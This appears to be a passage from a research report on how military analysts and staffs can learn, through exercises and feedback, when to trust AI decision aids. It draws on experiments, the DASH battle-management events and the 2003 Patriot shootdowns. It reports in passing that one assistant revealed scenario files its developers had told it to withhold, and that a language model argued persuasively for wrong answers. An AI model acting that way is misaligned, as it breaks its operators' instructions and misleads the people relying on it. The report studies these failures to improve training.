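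| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

With feedback, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but zero is well inside the interval for that difference. The estimated difference between the conditions with and without feedback was 0.34 (interval −0.01 to 0.69). Berger and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The contrast between studies with and without feedback is sharper where the AI explained its answers. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. The estimated effect of feedback in studies with explanations was 0.60 (0 to 0.94), while studies without explanations showed no sign of an effect. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check them. This would fit the earlier finding that a language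 model can produce persuasive arguments for wrong answers, since a person who never sees the correct answer cannot learn which kinds of argument to distrust.

But these figures are correlations between studies, so they cannot show that feedback caused the better results. Researchers who provide feedback probably want their participants to learn, so they may also choose tasks with a pattern to find, and the task would then explain some or all of the difference. The estimate for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 results, from at most ten studies. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the characteristics considered in the original review, one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change, but they could adjust only for recorded characteristics.

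Averages could also hide learning. If people do badly on the first 20 decisions and well on the last ten, the study's overall score will look mediocre. Only three of the ten feedback studies tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies with records of individual trials. Participants came to side with a better-performing AI over time only when they had informative signals.

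### Outcomes and cues

That last result agrees with an older finding in judgment research. In a typical experiment, people predict something from several cues, each only loosely related to the answer, as a doctor diagnoses an illness from symptoms. When the task is noisy, people learn it poorly from outcomes alone and do better when someone tells them how the cues relate to the answer. Berger and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth as evidence that it helps to direct people to a few relevant cues and tell them how to use each one.

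The Case A figures suggest why. From outcome feedback, an analyst learns that the vehicle was a truck and the aid called it a tank, but not whether the net, the shadow or the camera angle caused the mistake. The aid may also get the next camouflaged truck right. Testing every possible cause this way would take far more than the 75 images needed to confirm a single suspicion about nets. Analysts have fewer causes to test if they are given information about the cue, such as "Under nets, the aid is right 70% of the time, and analysts are right 80% of the time." They still have to recognise a net in a poor image, but that is probably easier to learn from feedback.

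The two kinds of information can work together when the aid displays its uncertainty. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army's research laboratory by Marusich, Files and colleagues, describes several experiments in which people practised with such displays. In one, participants saw how uncertain a bus's arrival time was, made a choice and learned how they had done. Their average performance improved over the experiment. In another, participants combined several uncertain estimates of a location, which is closer to intelligence work. With feedback, they improved on the display they had practised with and on others.

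In a follow-up, people who had practised the location task did another with a very different display. They were much faster than people without practice, but no more accurate. Marusich and colleagues add that the first two experiments don't show whether people learned to read the displays or just found a better strategy for the task. They still recommend practice with feedback, partly because a researcher who tests a display on beginners may mistake their inexperience for an inability to use the display.

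This is more promising than a warning to trust the aid less. Their review also notes that people's overall trust tends to fall more after a failure than it rises after a success, and can lag well behind changes in the aid's reliability. A few conspicuous failures in an exercise might therefore make analysts sceptical of every label, when they should doubt only those marked as uncertain.

### Trust where there is no right answer

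Some decisions in Case B have no correct answer for a controller to reveal. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions in a pilot for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They asked 263 civilians with no medical training to choose which casualty to treat in simulated emergencies. Participants then watched a simulated decision-maker handle similar cases, sometimes making the same choice they had and sometimes the opposite, and rated how much they trusted it.

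Participants trusted the AI more when it made the choice they would have made. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (p = 0.02). Ratings were somewhat lower when the AI gave no explanation, but that could be chance (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision. Their regression does not support this. Omitting an explanation had, if anything, a smaller effect when people agreed, and the difference could easily be chance.

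The pilot measured trust and had no right answers, so it could not measure discrimination. It does suggest that people who have no outcome to go by may judge an AI aid by how well it agrees with them. A staff could come to trust a planning model because its drafts resemble the staff's own plans. This is a reasonable test if the staff is good at planning. But if the staff and the model share a mistaken picture of the enemy, the staff will trust the model most on the plans where the staff most needs a second opinion.

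### From participants to staffs

Trained analysts might learn more than these participants did. The first three experiments by Jones and colleagues used psychology undergraduates with an average age of about 21, who earned nothing extra for correct answers. In the first experiment, conversations averaged 1.2 minutes. An officer whose plan will put soldiers at risk has more reason to check, and a good imagery analyst knows far more about tanks than most students know about physics. But expertise may protect them less than it seems. Students who rated themselves more expert in a subject answered its questions more accurately but were just as easily persuaded by the model. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade.

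People's failure to learn discrimination in half an hour is also weak evidence about what an analyst could learn in a month of exercises. The typical study in the re-analysis gave people about 30 decisions, but even a perfect learner would need hundreds of camouflaged images to be fairly sure of the small advantage in the Case A example.

Another gap is the effect of delayed feedback. The experiments with advisers and with the three-task AI gave people the correct answer immediately or not at all. The naval game described earlier delayed its results but had no comparison group with immediate feedback. These studies therefore can't show whether an analyst who gets the answers at the end of the day learns nearly as much as one who gets them after every image.

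These experiments also did not involve anything like a staff. In each, the person who decided whether to rely on the AI also saw the outcome, when there was one. In a headquarters, an intelligence officer may accept the model's estimate, a planner may build on it and the commander may choose the plan. If the estimate proves wrong, the commander may find out but the intelligence officer may not, and may accept the next estimate as readily as before. But a staff can also pool its experience. Ten analysts who each checked 115 images would together have the 1,150 that one analyst would need, if someone combined their results.

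Smith and colleagues recommend field experiments in settings such as military exercises, and longer studies that follow users after an AI makes errors. The trust rating they used would not be enough for such studies. Experimenters would need the same record of each decision that an after-action review needs, and enough of the aid's real errors to detect a difference in discrimination.

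## Whether exercise feedback is valid, timely and frequent enough

The people who run an exercise know, or can arrange to know, what was really in front of the aid. Analysts can learn from this only if the answers are correct, arrive while the analysts still remember their decisions, and cover enough decisions to distinguish a pattern from chance. Trainers can meet these conditions for vehicle labels with modest effort, but for plans they struggle to identify the correct answer and to provide enough practice.

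### Correct answers for labels

In Case A, exercise controllers place the vehicles, so they know what each one is and where it should be. A tracker on each vehicle shows its location more reliably than the script, because a truck may break down on the way. After the flight, software can match each label to the vehicle that was there at the time. Local traffic will not be in the record, so an analyst's label on a farmer's lorry should go unscored.

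The record covers every vehicle, whatever the analyst decided, so the feedback is not one-sided. To compare accepting the aid's advice with overriding it, a person needs to know how both would have turned out on the same cases, and operations usually reveal only one outcome. In the earlier example of 100 nominated sites, the officer learned nothing about the 30 he overrode. If a controller showed him the results for all 100, he would see that most of his overrides were mistakes.

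Analysts also need to know how well they would have done alone, so trainers should record their answers before the aid's label appears. Trainers could copy the design of the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public. Respondents used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or an adversary's. After answering, they saw a recommendation, which in some conditions came from an AI with high or low stated confidence and could be wrong. With both answers on record, a trainer can tell analysts how they and the aid each did on the same images.

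Before the experiment, respondents had five practice trials with immediate feedback, but no time pressure and no obscured images. Such practice teaches people to recognise aircraft, but gives them no experience of the aid or of the conditions in which they would most need to know how it tends to perform.

If the aid makes few mistakes on the vehicles trainers use, the trainers may be tempted to plant some, but planted mistakes may lack whatever features distinguish real ones.

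### Judging forecasts and plans

Forecasts of enemy intent can be checked in an exercise, because the enemy commander is a colleague who can write down what he plans to do. If he gives the controllers a note of his intentions every few hours, they can compare the aid's forecast with it even when the staff's preparations deter him from acting. A staff that moved a battalion to a river crossing would then learn that the enemy had intended to cross, even if he was deterred from crossing. He has to write the note beforehand, because he may later misremember how firm his plan was.

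Plans have no such answer, so a computer simulation or an umpire determines how they turn out, and either result depends on assumptions. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) provides a small example. Ten employees of a simulation company, none with military experience, protected a simulated site using a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. In half of the runs, a language model suggested what to do next. The simulation counted a threat as resolved once the units its designers had specified arrived and dealt with it, so advice was good if it sent those units.

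That is reasonable for a lost civilian at the gate, but a battle has many possible solutions. A plan that relies on surprise gains nothing from it in a simulation where surprise has no effect, and a plan that exploits a quirk of the software may win easily. Umpires can allow for things the software leaves out, but players may dispute their rulings, and there is no correct answer to settle the dispute.

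Price and colleagues also found that an exercise can make an aid look far better than it is. Their assistant drew on the files that set up the scenario, so participants could learn what would happen next by asking it. The developers had instructed it not to reveal this, but whether it complied seemed to depend on the version of the underlying model. A staff that trained with such an aid would learn to trust forecasts that no aid could make in war. Trainers can prevent this by keeping the script on a system that the aid cannot access.

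In a simulation, unlike in a war, controllers can also run the rejected plan. In the earlier example, it took about 154 trials to tell good plans from poor ones reliably. A simulation that runs without human operators could play two plans 77 times each overnight. The staff would then see results for both plans, and luck would affect the comparison much less, but they would learn only which plan was better under the simulation's assumptions. Controllers can partly check whether the result depends on those assumptions by repeating the runs with a stronger enemy or worse weather. In a command-post exercise where people move the simulated units, a single rerun could take days.

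### From the decision to the review

The wait for an after-action review depends on how long the unit trains without a pause. In lane training, the wait may be minutes. In a headquarters that fights a simulated battle all week, someone who accepted a forecast on Monday may not discuss it until Friday.

The review may not cover a given decision to accept or override an aid. The Army's four steps for a review don't require a facilitator to go through these decisions individually, and there is too little time to do so. In a one-hour review after an analyst has handled 200 labels, each label would get 18 seconds, even if the review covered nothing else.

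The remedy is to log each decision and the reason for it at the time, then replay a selection the same day. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022), a paper from the Army's research laboratory and its partners, proposes a simulation engine that records all the decisions people and AIs make, so that researchers can look for patterns in them and design more realistic wargames. Trainers could show participants the same record. Many exercises probably have suitable equipment already. Keiser covered 113 after-action reviews from 91 studies in *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* and found that technology was common, but usually in a supporting role, most often during the task itself (92%).

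People should record their reasons before they learn the outcome, because knowing it changes what they remember. In the 1970s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the likelihood of possible results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Similarly, an analyst who learns that a "truck" was a rocket launcher may sincerely but wrongly remember having had doubts. A questionnaire at the end of an exercise is a poor substitute for recording reasons along the way. Parakh and Feigh asked players of their naval game to explain their trust in each adviser only after the last game, when the players had made dozens of decisions and could hardly have accounted for each one.

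Writing down a reason for each of 200 labels would take an analyst 33 minutes at ten seconds per label. If trainers asked for reasons only after overrides, accepting the AI's label would be easier than overriding it, which would encourage over-reliance. They could instead ask after every override and a random sample of acceptances.

Acceptances are harder to interpret, because an analyst who accepts a label may have studied the image or never looked at it. Price and colleagues used an eye tracker and found that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant. The same device could show whether an analyst had looked at the vehicle before accepting its label.

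Giving the answers immediately would often spoil a large exercise. If a controller tells the analyst that a supposed truck is really a launcher, the staff learns where to find a launcher. The controllers therefore have to wait until play stops for the day, or until the vehicle has moved and its old position no longer matters. In a drill on stored images, the answers can't affect an ongoing battle, so the analyst can see each one within seconds.

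### How many decisions are enough

In the Case A example, the aid is right on 70% of camouflaged images and the analyst on 80%. Suppose earlier tests without the aid have already firmly established the analyst's 80%. The analyst then needs the correct labels for about 109 camouflaged images to have an 80% chance of detecting that the aid is less accurate, using a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false positive. The aid will get about 76 of them right, whereas an aid as good as the analyst would get about 87. The analyst needed about 230 images when their own accuracy also had to be estimated from the same images.

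If one image in five shows a camouflaged vehicle, it takes about 545 images to get 109 that do. A live exercise that produced 100 images would contain about 20. In about 24% of such exercises, the aid would get 16 or more of these right and so look at least as good as the analyst.

Learning to recognise rare failures takes even more practice. An aid might fail dangerously in 2% of cases, for example by labelling a bus as a tank or overlooking an enemy brigade. A staff that received four recommendations a day in a ten-day exercise would see 40, with a 45% chance (0.98^40) that none was a dangerous failure. It would need 149 recommendations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The staff could seldom tell from one failure what caused it, and would need 313 recommendations for a 95% chance of seeing at least three.

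People who have seen no failures may conclude that there are none to worry about. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by sampling outcomes. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was the choice of 64% of those who read the odds and 28% of those who sampled.

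Small samples explain part of this. The typical participant drew about 15 outcomes, split between the two options, and a 10% event has a 43% chance of not appearing in eight draws. People also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The size of the gap varies, and a 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues put it at about 20 percentage points for choices between a safe option and a risky one. The gap can also reverse, as when a staff that saw a dangerous failure yesterday expects another today.

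Rare targets are also easy to overlook. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An analyst checking a very accurate aid for mistakes has a similar task, and may well miss a larger share of the mistakes as they become rarer.

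The obvious remedy is short, repeated drills, separate from the large exercise. If an analyst spends 20 seconds on each stored image, including time for the answer, 109 camouflaged images take about 36 minutes. For forecasts, trainers could stop the recording of a past exercise at a chosen hour, show the staff the information available then and the aid's forecast, and then reveal what the enemy did. A staff might get through 20 of these in an afternoon, whereas a whole command-post exercise may produce only a few choices between complete plans.

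Units can also pool their experience. Four staffs that each received 40 recommendations would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one dangerous failure between them. CSET recommends that military units document AI flaws and users' mistakes so that others don't repeat them. These records would also give trainers real failures to use in drills.

Wolfe's group found some support for drills in a later experiment. Brief bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep finding targets when these became rare and the feedback stopped. But the bursts mainly made people more willing to report a target, not better at telling targets from other objects, so false alarms rose as misses fell. A drill full of the aid's errors could likewise make analysts override the aid more often without making them better at telling when it is wrong.

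That would do harm in the field. By the earlier formula, when a quarter of the advice is wrong, overriding does more good than harm if people are more than three times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. When only 2% is wrong, they must be more than 49 times as likely. If overlooking a dangerous failure does 20 times as much harm as overriding good advice, that threshold of 49 falls to about 2.5. Trainers who fill a drill with failures should therefore tell analysts the real failure rate and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

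### Evidence that exercises teach

Two meta-analyses provide good evidence that people learn from reviewing their own performance. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that people who had debriefs outperformed those who did not by 0.67 standard deviations. Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, covered 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a gain of 0.79 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of analysts' accuracy were five percentage points, the larger gain would be about four points. In the 200-image example, knowing when to override the aid added only two points.

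These averages warrant some caution. The Australian Catholic University (ACU) summarized both analyses and rated the overall quality of the earlier one as modest, because its studies varied in quality and their results differed widely. ACU also notes that some of those studies did not assign people to groups at random. In such a study, a unit that chose to hold reviews may also have had better leaders.

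The analyses also do not isolate the skill of judging an aid. They measure improvement in whatever task people practised and discussed, from treating patients to flying aircraft. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found larger gains when the subject of the review matched the outcome researchers measured. A staff that spends its review on how quickly it issued orders should therefore expect to get better at issuing orders, but has little reason to expect to get better at spotting bad forecasts.

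The most famous military example is Topgun, the air-combat school that the US Navy opened in 1969 after its fighter pilots' disappointing results early in the Vietnam War. Instructors flew as the enemy, then reviewed each fight in detail with the students. By the usual figures, Navy pilots shot down about 2.4 enemy aircraft for every one they lost in air combat before the 1968 bombing pause, and about 12.5 after fighting resumed. The US Air Force, which had made no comparable change, stayed at about two to one.

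The comparison with the Air Force makes this better evidence than most wartime statistics, but the Navy's 12.5 to 1 ratio is based on about 25 victories and two losses, so two more losses would have halved it. The Navy also had better missiles and radar support by then, and the two services flew over different areas against different mixes of enemy aircraft. Training probably helped, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

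They also provide little evidence about the value of instruments. On an instrumented range, pods on each aircraft transmit its position, and a computer works out whether a simulated missile would have hit. These ranges came into use only in the early 1970s, so most of the pilots behind the 12.5 figure had probably trained without one. The ranges' value is easier to see in debriefings, where pilots had previously reconstructed fights from notes and memory and could argue about who had shot whom.

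An instrumented range gives both kinds of answer discussed above. The aircraft's positions are recorded, like those of the vehicles in Case A, but a computer calculates whether a missile would have hit. If the simulated missile performs better than the real one, pilots will learn to fire from too far away.

### Exercises with AI aids in 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of events in Las Vegas where battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, work with new AI tools. The events are mainly meant to develop software, but they bring together operators, AI tools and people who judge the results, which is most of what is needed to teach operators when to rely on AI.

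The published results are mostly about speed and output. According to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*, average decision time fell sevenfold in the first of the three events in 2025. In the second, tools chose weapons for targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools took less than ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people working alone and were about as accurate. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a general who took part reported a smaller difference, with ten options from the machine and three from the human team.

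The general also described the kind of mistake the machines made, such as proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor when the weather was too cloudy for it. This error is promising for training because a crew can check the weapon and the weather. The Department of War adds that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. At least two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations must therefore have had a common cause. A crew might have learned to recognise it, but once a fault is that well understood, it is better to fix the software. Crews that had learned to watch for the fault would then have to unlearn the habit.

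In the third event, evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's plans, which took them about 19 minutes each. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual data, while the company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance for its software.

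The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, and crews may have worked with worse ones. But if a tool's plans were valid 97% of the time, crews would see few invalid plans to learn from. Someone who examined 20 plans would have a 54% chance of seeing no invalid ones.

Participants came to trust the tools more, according to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*. One lieutenant arrived sceptical but left thinking that some of the output was "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Her trust may have been justified, since the best tool made better plans than people did. But she could have reached that view without learning which parts of the output to rewrite.

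Evaluators had to judge individual plans to calculate the 97% and the 48%, so they had the answers that crews would have needed. Nothing in the public accounts indicates that crews saw these verdicts plan by plan, and there is no figure for how often crews accepted an invalid plan. According to DVIDS, the simulation could not fully include weather, so controllers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. Crews may therefore have had little chance to learn whether the tools still ignored cloud.

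DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) describes a larger event in May 2026, in which the Air Force combined three kinds of tool to identify objects, match weapons and other capabilities to them, and draft courses of action. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier, and could now complete five or six. The Air Force was still analysing the data. Errors are harder to trace in a chain of tools. A bad plan may result from a wrong label two steps earlier, but a crew that sees only the plan will probably blame the planning tool.

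Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes what appears to be the same event. It quotes an official who said that software assessed each trial in real time and showed operators and vendors measures of how the process had gone. These measures were meant to show the benefit of adding the tools. A crew could learn from them that it had worked faster, but would need other information to learn that it should have rejected a particular recommendation. DefenseScoop reports that operators told developers about flaws in the tools' reasoning, so much of what they noticed went into improving the software. To turn such an event into training, organisers would need to log what each crew did with each recommendation and show the crew the evaluators' verdicts that evening.

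The British study by Price and colleagues measured performance more closely and found no benefit from the aid. When threats came quickly, participants investigated 84% of them without the assistant and 67% with it, probably because reading its text took their attention off the map. They resolved about 42% either way. The researchers thought most of the suggestions were credible but did not objectively assess their accuracy, so they could not have told participants which advice was wrong. Participants rated their trust at 70 out of 100 when the pace was slow and about 53 when it was fast. The assistant may have been less useful at the faster pace, or participants may have had less time to use it. Because the accuracy of the suggestions is unknown, we can't tell whether the lower trust was justified.

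### The four kinds of exercise compared

The table assumes that trainers log decisions and reveal the correct answers as soon as they can without spoiling the exercise.

| Exercise | Case | Are the answers correct? | How soon can they come? | Are there enough decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Live exercise** | A: labels | Yes, if trackers record where the vehicles are | Same day | Seldom, because flights and vehicles are costly |
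| | B: forecasts and plans | For forecasts, if the enemy commander records his intentions; for plans, umpires decide | At a pause or the end of the day | No, perhaps one or two plans |
| **Simulator drill** | A: labels | Yes, though images that nobody could identify are missing | Within seconds | Yes, hundreds in a sitting |
| | B: forecasts and plans | For forecasts drawn from recorded exercises; for plans, only under the simulation's assumptions | Within minutes for forecasts; overnight for repeated runs of a plan | For forecasts, over several sessions; for plans, few |
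| **Command-post exercise** | A: labels | Yes, but simulated images may not produce the aid's real errors | Same day | Sometimes, if the simulation supplies enough images |
| | B: forecasts and plans | For forecasts, if the enemy commander records his intentions; for plans, only under the simulation's assumptions | Same day for forecasts; at a later review for plans | Dozens of forecasts at most, and few plans |
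| **Wargame** | A: labels | Seldom relevant, because players rarely label images | Not applicable | No |
| | B: forecasts and plans | For forecasts, if the opposing players record their intentions; for plans, umpires, players or a model decide | After each turn | A few turns a day, or more with software to work out results |

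## Whether lessons from exercises hold in operations

Analysts who get prompt, correct feedback on hundreds of decisions in an exercise can still learn the wrong lesson about when an aid fails, because it may fail differently in war. In Hogarth's terms, the learning setting would then not match the target setting. The US Army's Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, is a well-documented example of such a mismatch.

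### Patriot in 2003

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software labels each one, for example as an aircraft or a missile. In 2003 the software used programmed criteria rather than a model trained on data, but crews still had to decide whether to believe its labels. The crew has to authorise a launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

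On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired and hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base, killing both airmen. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry, the crew had followed the rules for self-defence.

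The inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. The software's criteria were also generic. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

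Training was one cause among several. The Tornado's crew did not know that their identification equipment was faulty. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory, later reviewed both shootdowns for the Army. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but that operator training never covered this. Crews practised fixed routines, and their units judged them on how well they performed them. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that operators had learned to trust the software. It added that the electronic identification system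 had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. Exercises had therefore exposed one of the weaknesses, but nobody had fixed it.

The software's alerts were also less reliable in Iraq than they would have been in most drills, because there were so many friendly aircraft for each enemy missile. Over 30 days, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. US batteries made 11 engagements in all, and two of them (18%) were mistakes. That is only about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, though the rate is rough because many sorties probably passed nowhere near a Patriot battery. At that rate, an exercise with 100 friendly flights would have about a 0.5% chance of producing even one mistake. In a drill with 100 friendly aircraft and 100 enemy missiles, a crew that fired at everything labelled a missile would be right more than 99.9% of the time.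 The crew could learn from perfect feedback to trust the label, and then be wrong in nearly one engagement in five with the same software in Iraq.

General suspicion would not have solved the problem, because nine of the 11 targets were real missiles. By the earlier formula, holding fire would have led to fewer mistakes only if crews were more than 4.5 times as likely to hold fire on an aircraft as on a missile.

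### The second shootdown and the disputes

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how, on 2 April, radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the strike killed its pilot. The precaution meant that an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire, and the crews had had less than two weeks to get used to it.

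US Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and a command centre each mistook the aircraft for a missile, and the centre deliberately ordered the launch. Each new report made the operators more confident that they were all seeing the same hostile missile. Hawley's account instead describes a false track and an accidental launch order.

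An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided against any discipline, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the command's investigation had found violations of standard launch procedures.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed transponder. The RAF inquiry also listed training as a contributory factor. The RAF estimates that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. The Defense Science Board, whose full report is classified, warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what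 had gone wrong.

The case is good evidence that Patriot training left out something crews needed. It is weaker evidence that different training would have saved either aircraft, because the inquiries could not compare the crews involved with crews that had experienced false alarms.

### Other differences between exercises and war

Exercise data may be unusually clean. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and says deception can skew the data. In the Case A example, the aid is right on 95% of clear images and the analyst on 85%, so the analyst learns to accept the aid's labels. If the aid's developers trained it on images of the same ranges that the exercise uses, its accuracy might fall to 75% over a foreign city. The analyst should then rely on their own judgment, provided their accuracy there stays above 75%.

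Exercises can also teach analysts to override an aid more often than they should in operations. For example, an aid trained on photographs may do badly on the computer-generated images in a simulator.

An enemy who knows about the aid can exploit what analysts have learned. Suppose the enemy places 40 decoy tanks in the open, alongside the 160 vehicles already in clear view, and the aid labels every decoy a tank. Its accuracy on clear images falls from 95% to 76%. Analysts who learned to be careful only with camouflaged vehicles will accept all 40 decoys as tanks. The Royal Australian Air Force recommends realistic testing with red-teaming, in which people play the enemy. The opposing force in an exercise could try to fool the aid, but analysts would still see only the tricks that their own side had thought of.

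Exercises also usually pack events closer together than operations do, because participants' time is expensive. The general who asked for Hawley's review wanted to know how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In a compressed exercise, crews practise the minute of panic without the hours before it. Someone who catches an aid's errors when they come every ten minutes may miss one that comes after three quiet weeks.

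Higher stakes could increase or decrease reliance on AI aids. A crew that waits for a second look at a missile risks a bad score in an exercise but death in war, so in war it may fire sooner than it did in practice. A planning staff with several hours to spare might check a draft more carefully than it did in exercises, because soldiers will have to carry out the plan.

### New versions of the aid

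An update to the aid can make a useful habit harmful. In the Case A example, the aid labels 28 of the 40 camouflaged vehicles correctly and the analyst labels 32 correctly, so an analyst who labels these vehicles without the aid gets four more right than the aid would. If the supplier then retrains the aid on vehicles under nets and it gets 36 right, the same habit produces four fewer correct labels than relying on the aid. The analyst may not notice the change, because the screen looks the same and operations seldom reveal which overrides were mistakes.

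Military software has traditionally changed slowly. In 2006 the Army was preparing a unit to test the sixth major build of Patriot's software, and the user test of the seventh did not begin until May 2012, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. Even at that pace, training fell behind. Hawley watched the unit prepare for the earlier test and found that it completed its training events but did not meet its performance objectives. Mistaken shootdowns like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Army evaluators concluded that the new build required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) quotes the Pentagon's director of testing, who said much the same about a later test.

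Aids built on commercial AI models could change far more often. If a new model took the lead every seven weeks, a unit that held one exercise a year and always used the leading model would go through about seven models between exercises. This is an extreme case, because the military need not replace the model on its network each time the lead changes. But even with an update every three months, the unit would spend at least nine months of the year using versions it had not trained on.

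Shorter drills could keep up with updates to the aid better than annual exercises. Analysts could repeat the 36-minute drill described earlier after each update to see whether the aid still does worse than they do on camouflaged vehicles. CSET recommends that units certify regularly on their AI systems and appoint an officer to pass on new information about them. That officer could tell analysts which of the aid's weaknesses an update had removed, but only with test results.

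### When an adviser gets worse

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed public data from earlier studies to examine what people do when an aid's accuracy changes without warning. In one study, 100 people made 30 chess decisions with an AI's advice. After the 20th decision, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

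| Decisions | The AI's accuracy | Share of good moves by players whose AI got worse |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | 80% | 69.6% |
| 21 to 25 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 26 to 30 | 20% | 32.8% |

Immediately after the change, players did about as well as if they had accepted every suggestion. They then recovered 12 percentage points, or about a quarter of what they had lost. Only four of the 48 players (8.3%) whose earlier results were good enough for the comparison were back to at least 90% of their former level in the last five decisions. The quality of the moves players chose before seeing the advice did not collapse in the same way, so the positions had not simply become harder.

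Ten decisions are too few to show whether players would have recovered fully. Liu also does not say what feedback players received after each move, which would affect how quickly they could learn that the AI had changed. The AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, a far larger change than most updates or new theatres are likely to cause, and large enough to notice after a few results. If an aid's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, an analyst who learned the correct answer every time would still have about a one-in-five chance of seeing no errors in ten images.

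### Habits that might carry over

Some habits do not depend on any particular aid, such as a staff asking how old the data is or looking for a source independent of the aid. Both make as much sense after an update as before it. The age of the data would have been a good question to ask about the school in Minab, whatever had put it on the target list.

Patriot provides some support for this. The RAF inquiry thought that a crew with access to the wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. But the same habit can fail, as it did in the second shootdown. According to Central Command, the operators had a second source, another Patriot battery, and its agreement made them more confident in a mistake. To use the habit well, they would have had to know that two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can make the same error. Putting the launchers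 on standby was also a sensible general precaution, but it failed because of a detail of how automatic mode worked.

After the war, the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's labels. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests of new software, particularly when unscripted events put crews in situations they had not trained for. This suggests that crews had learned particular cases better than the general habit of questioning the labels. However, Hawley gives no error rates, so the training may still have made mistakes less common.

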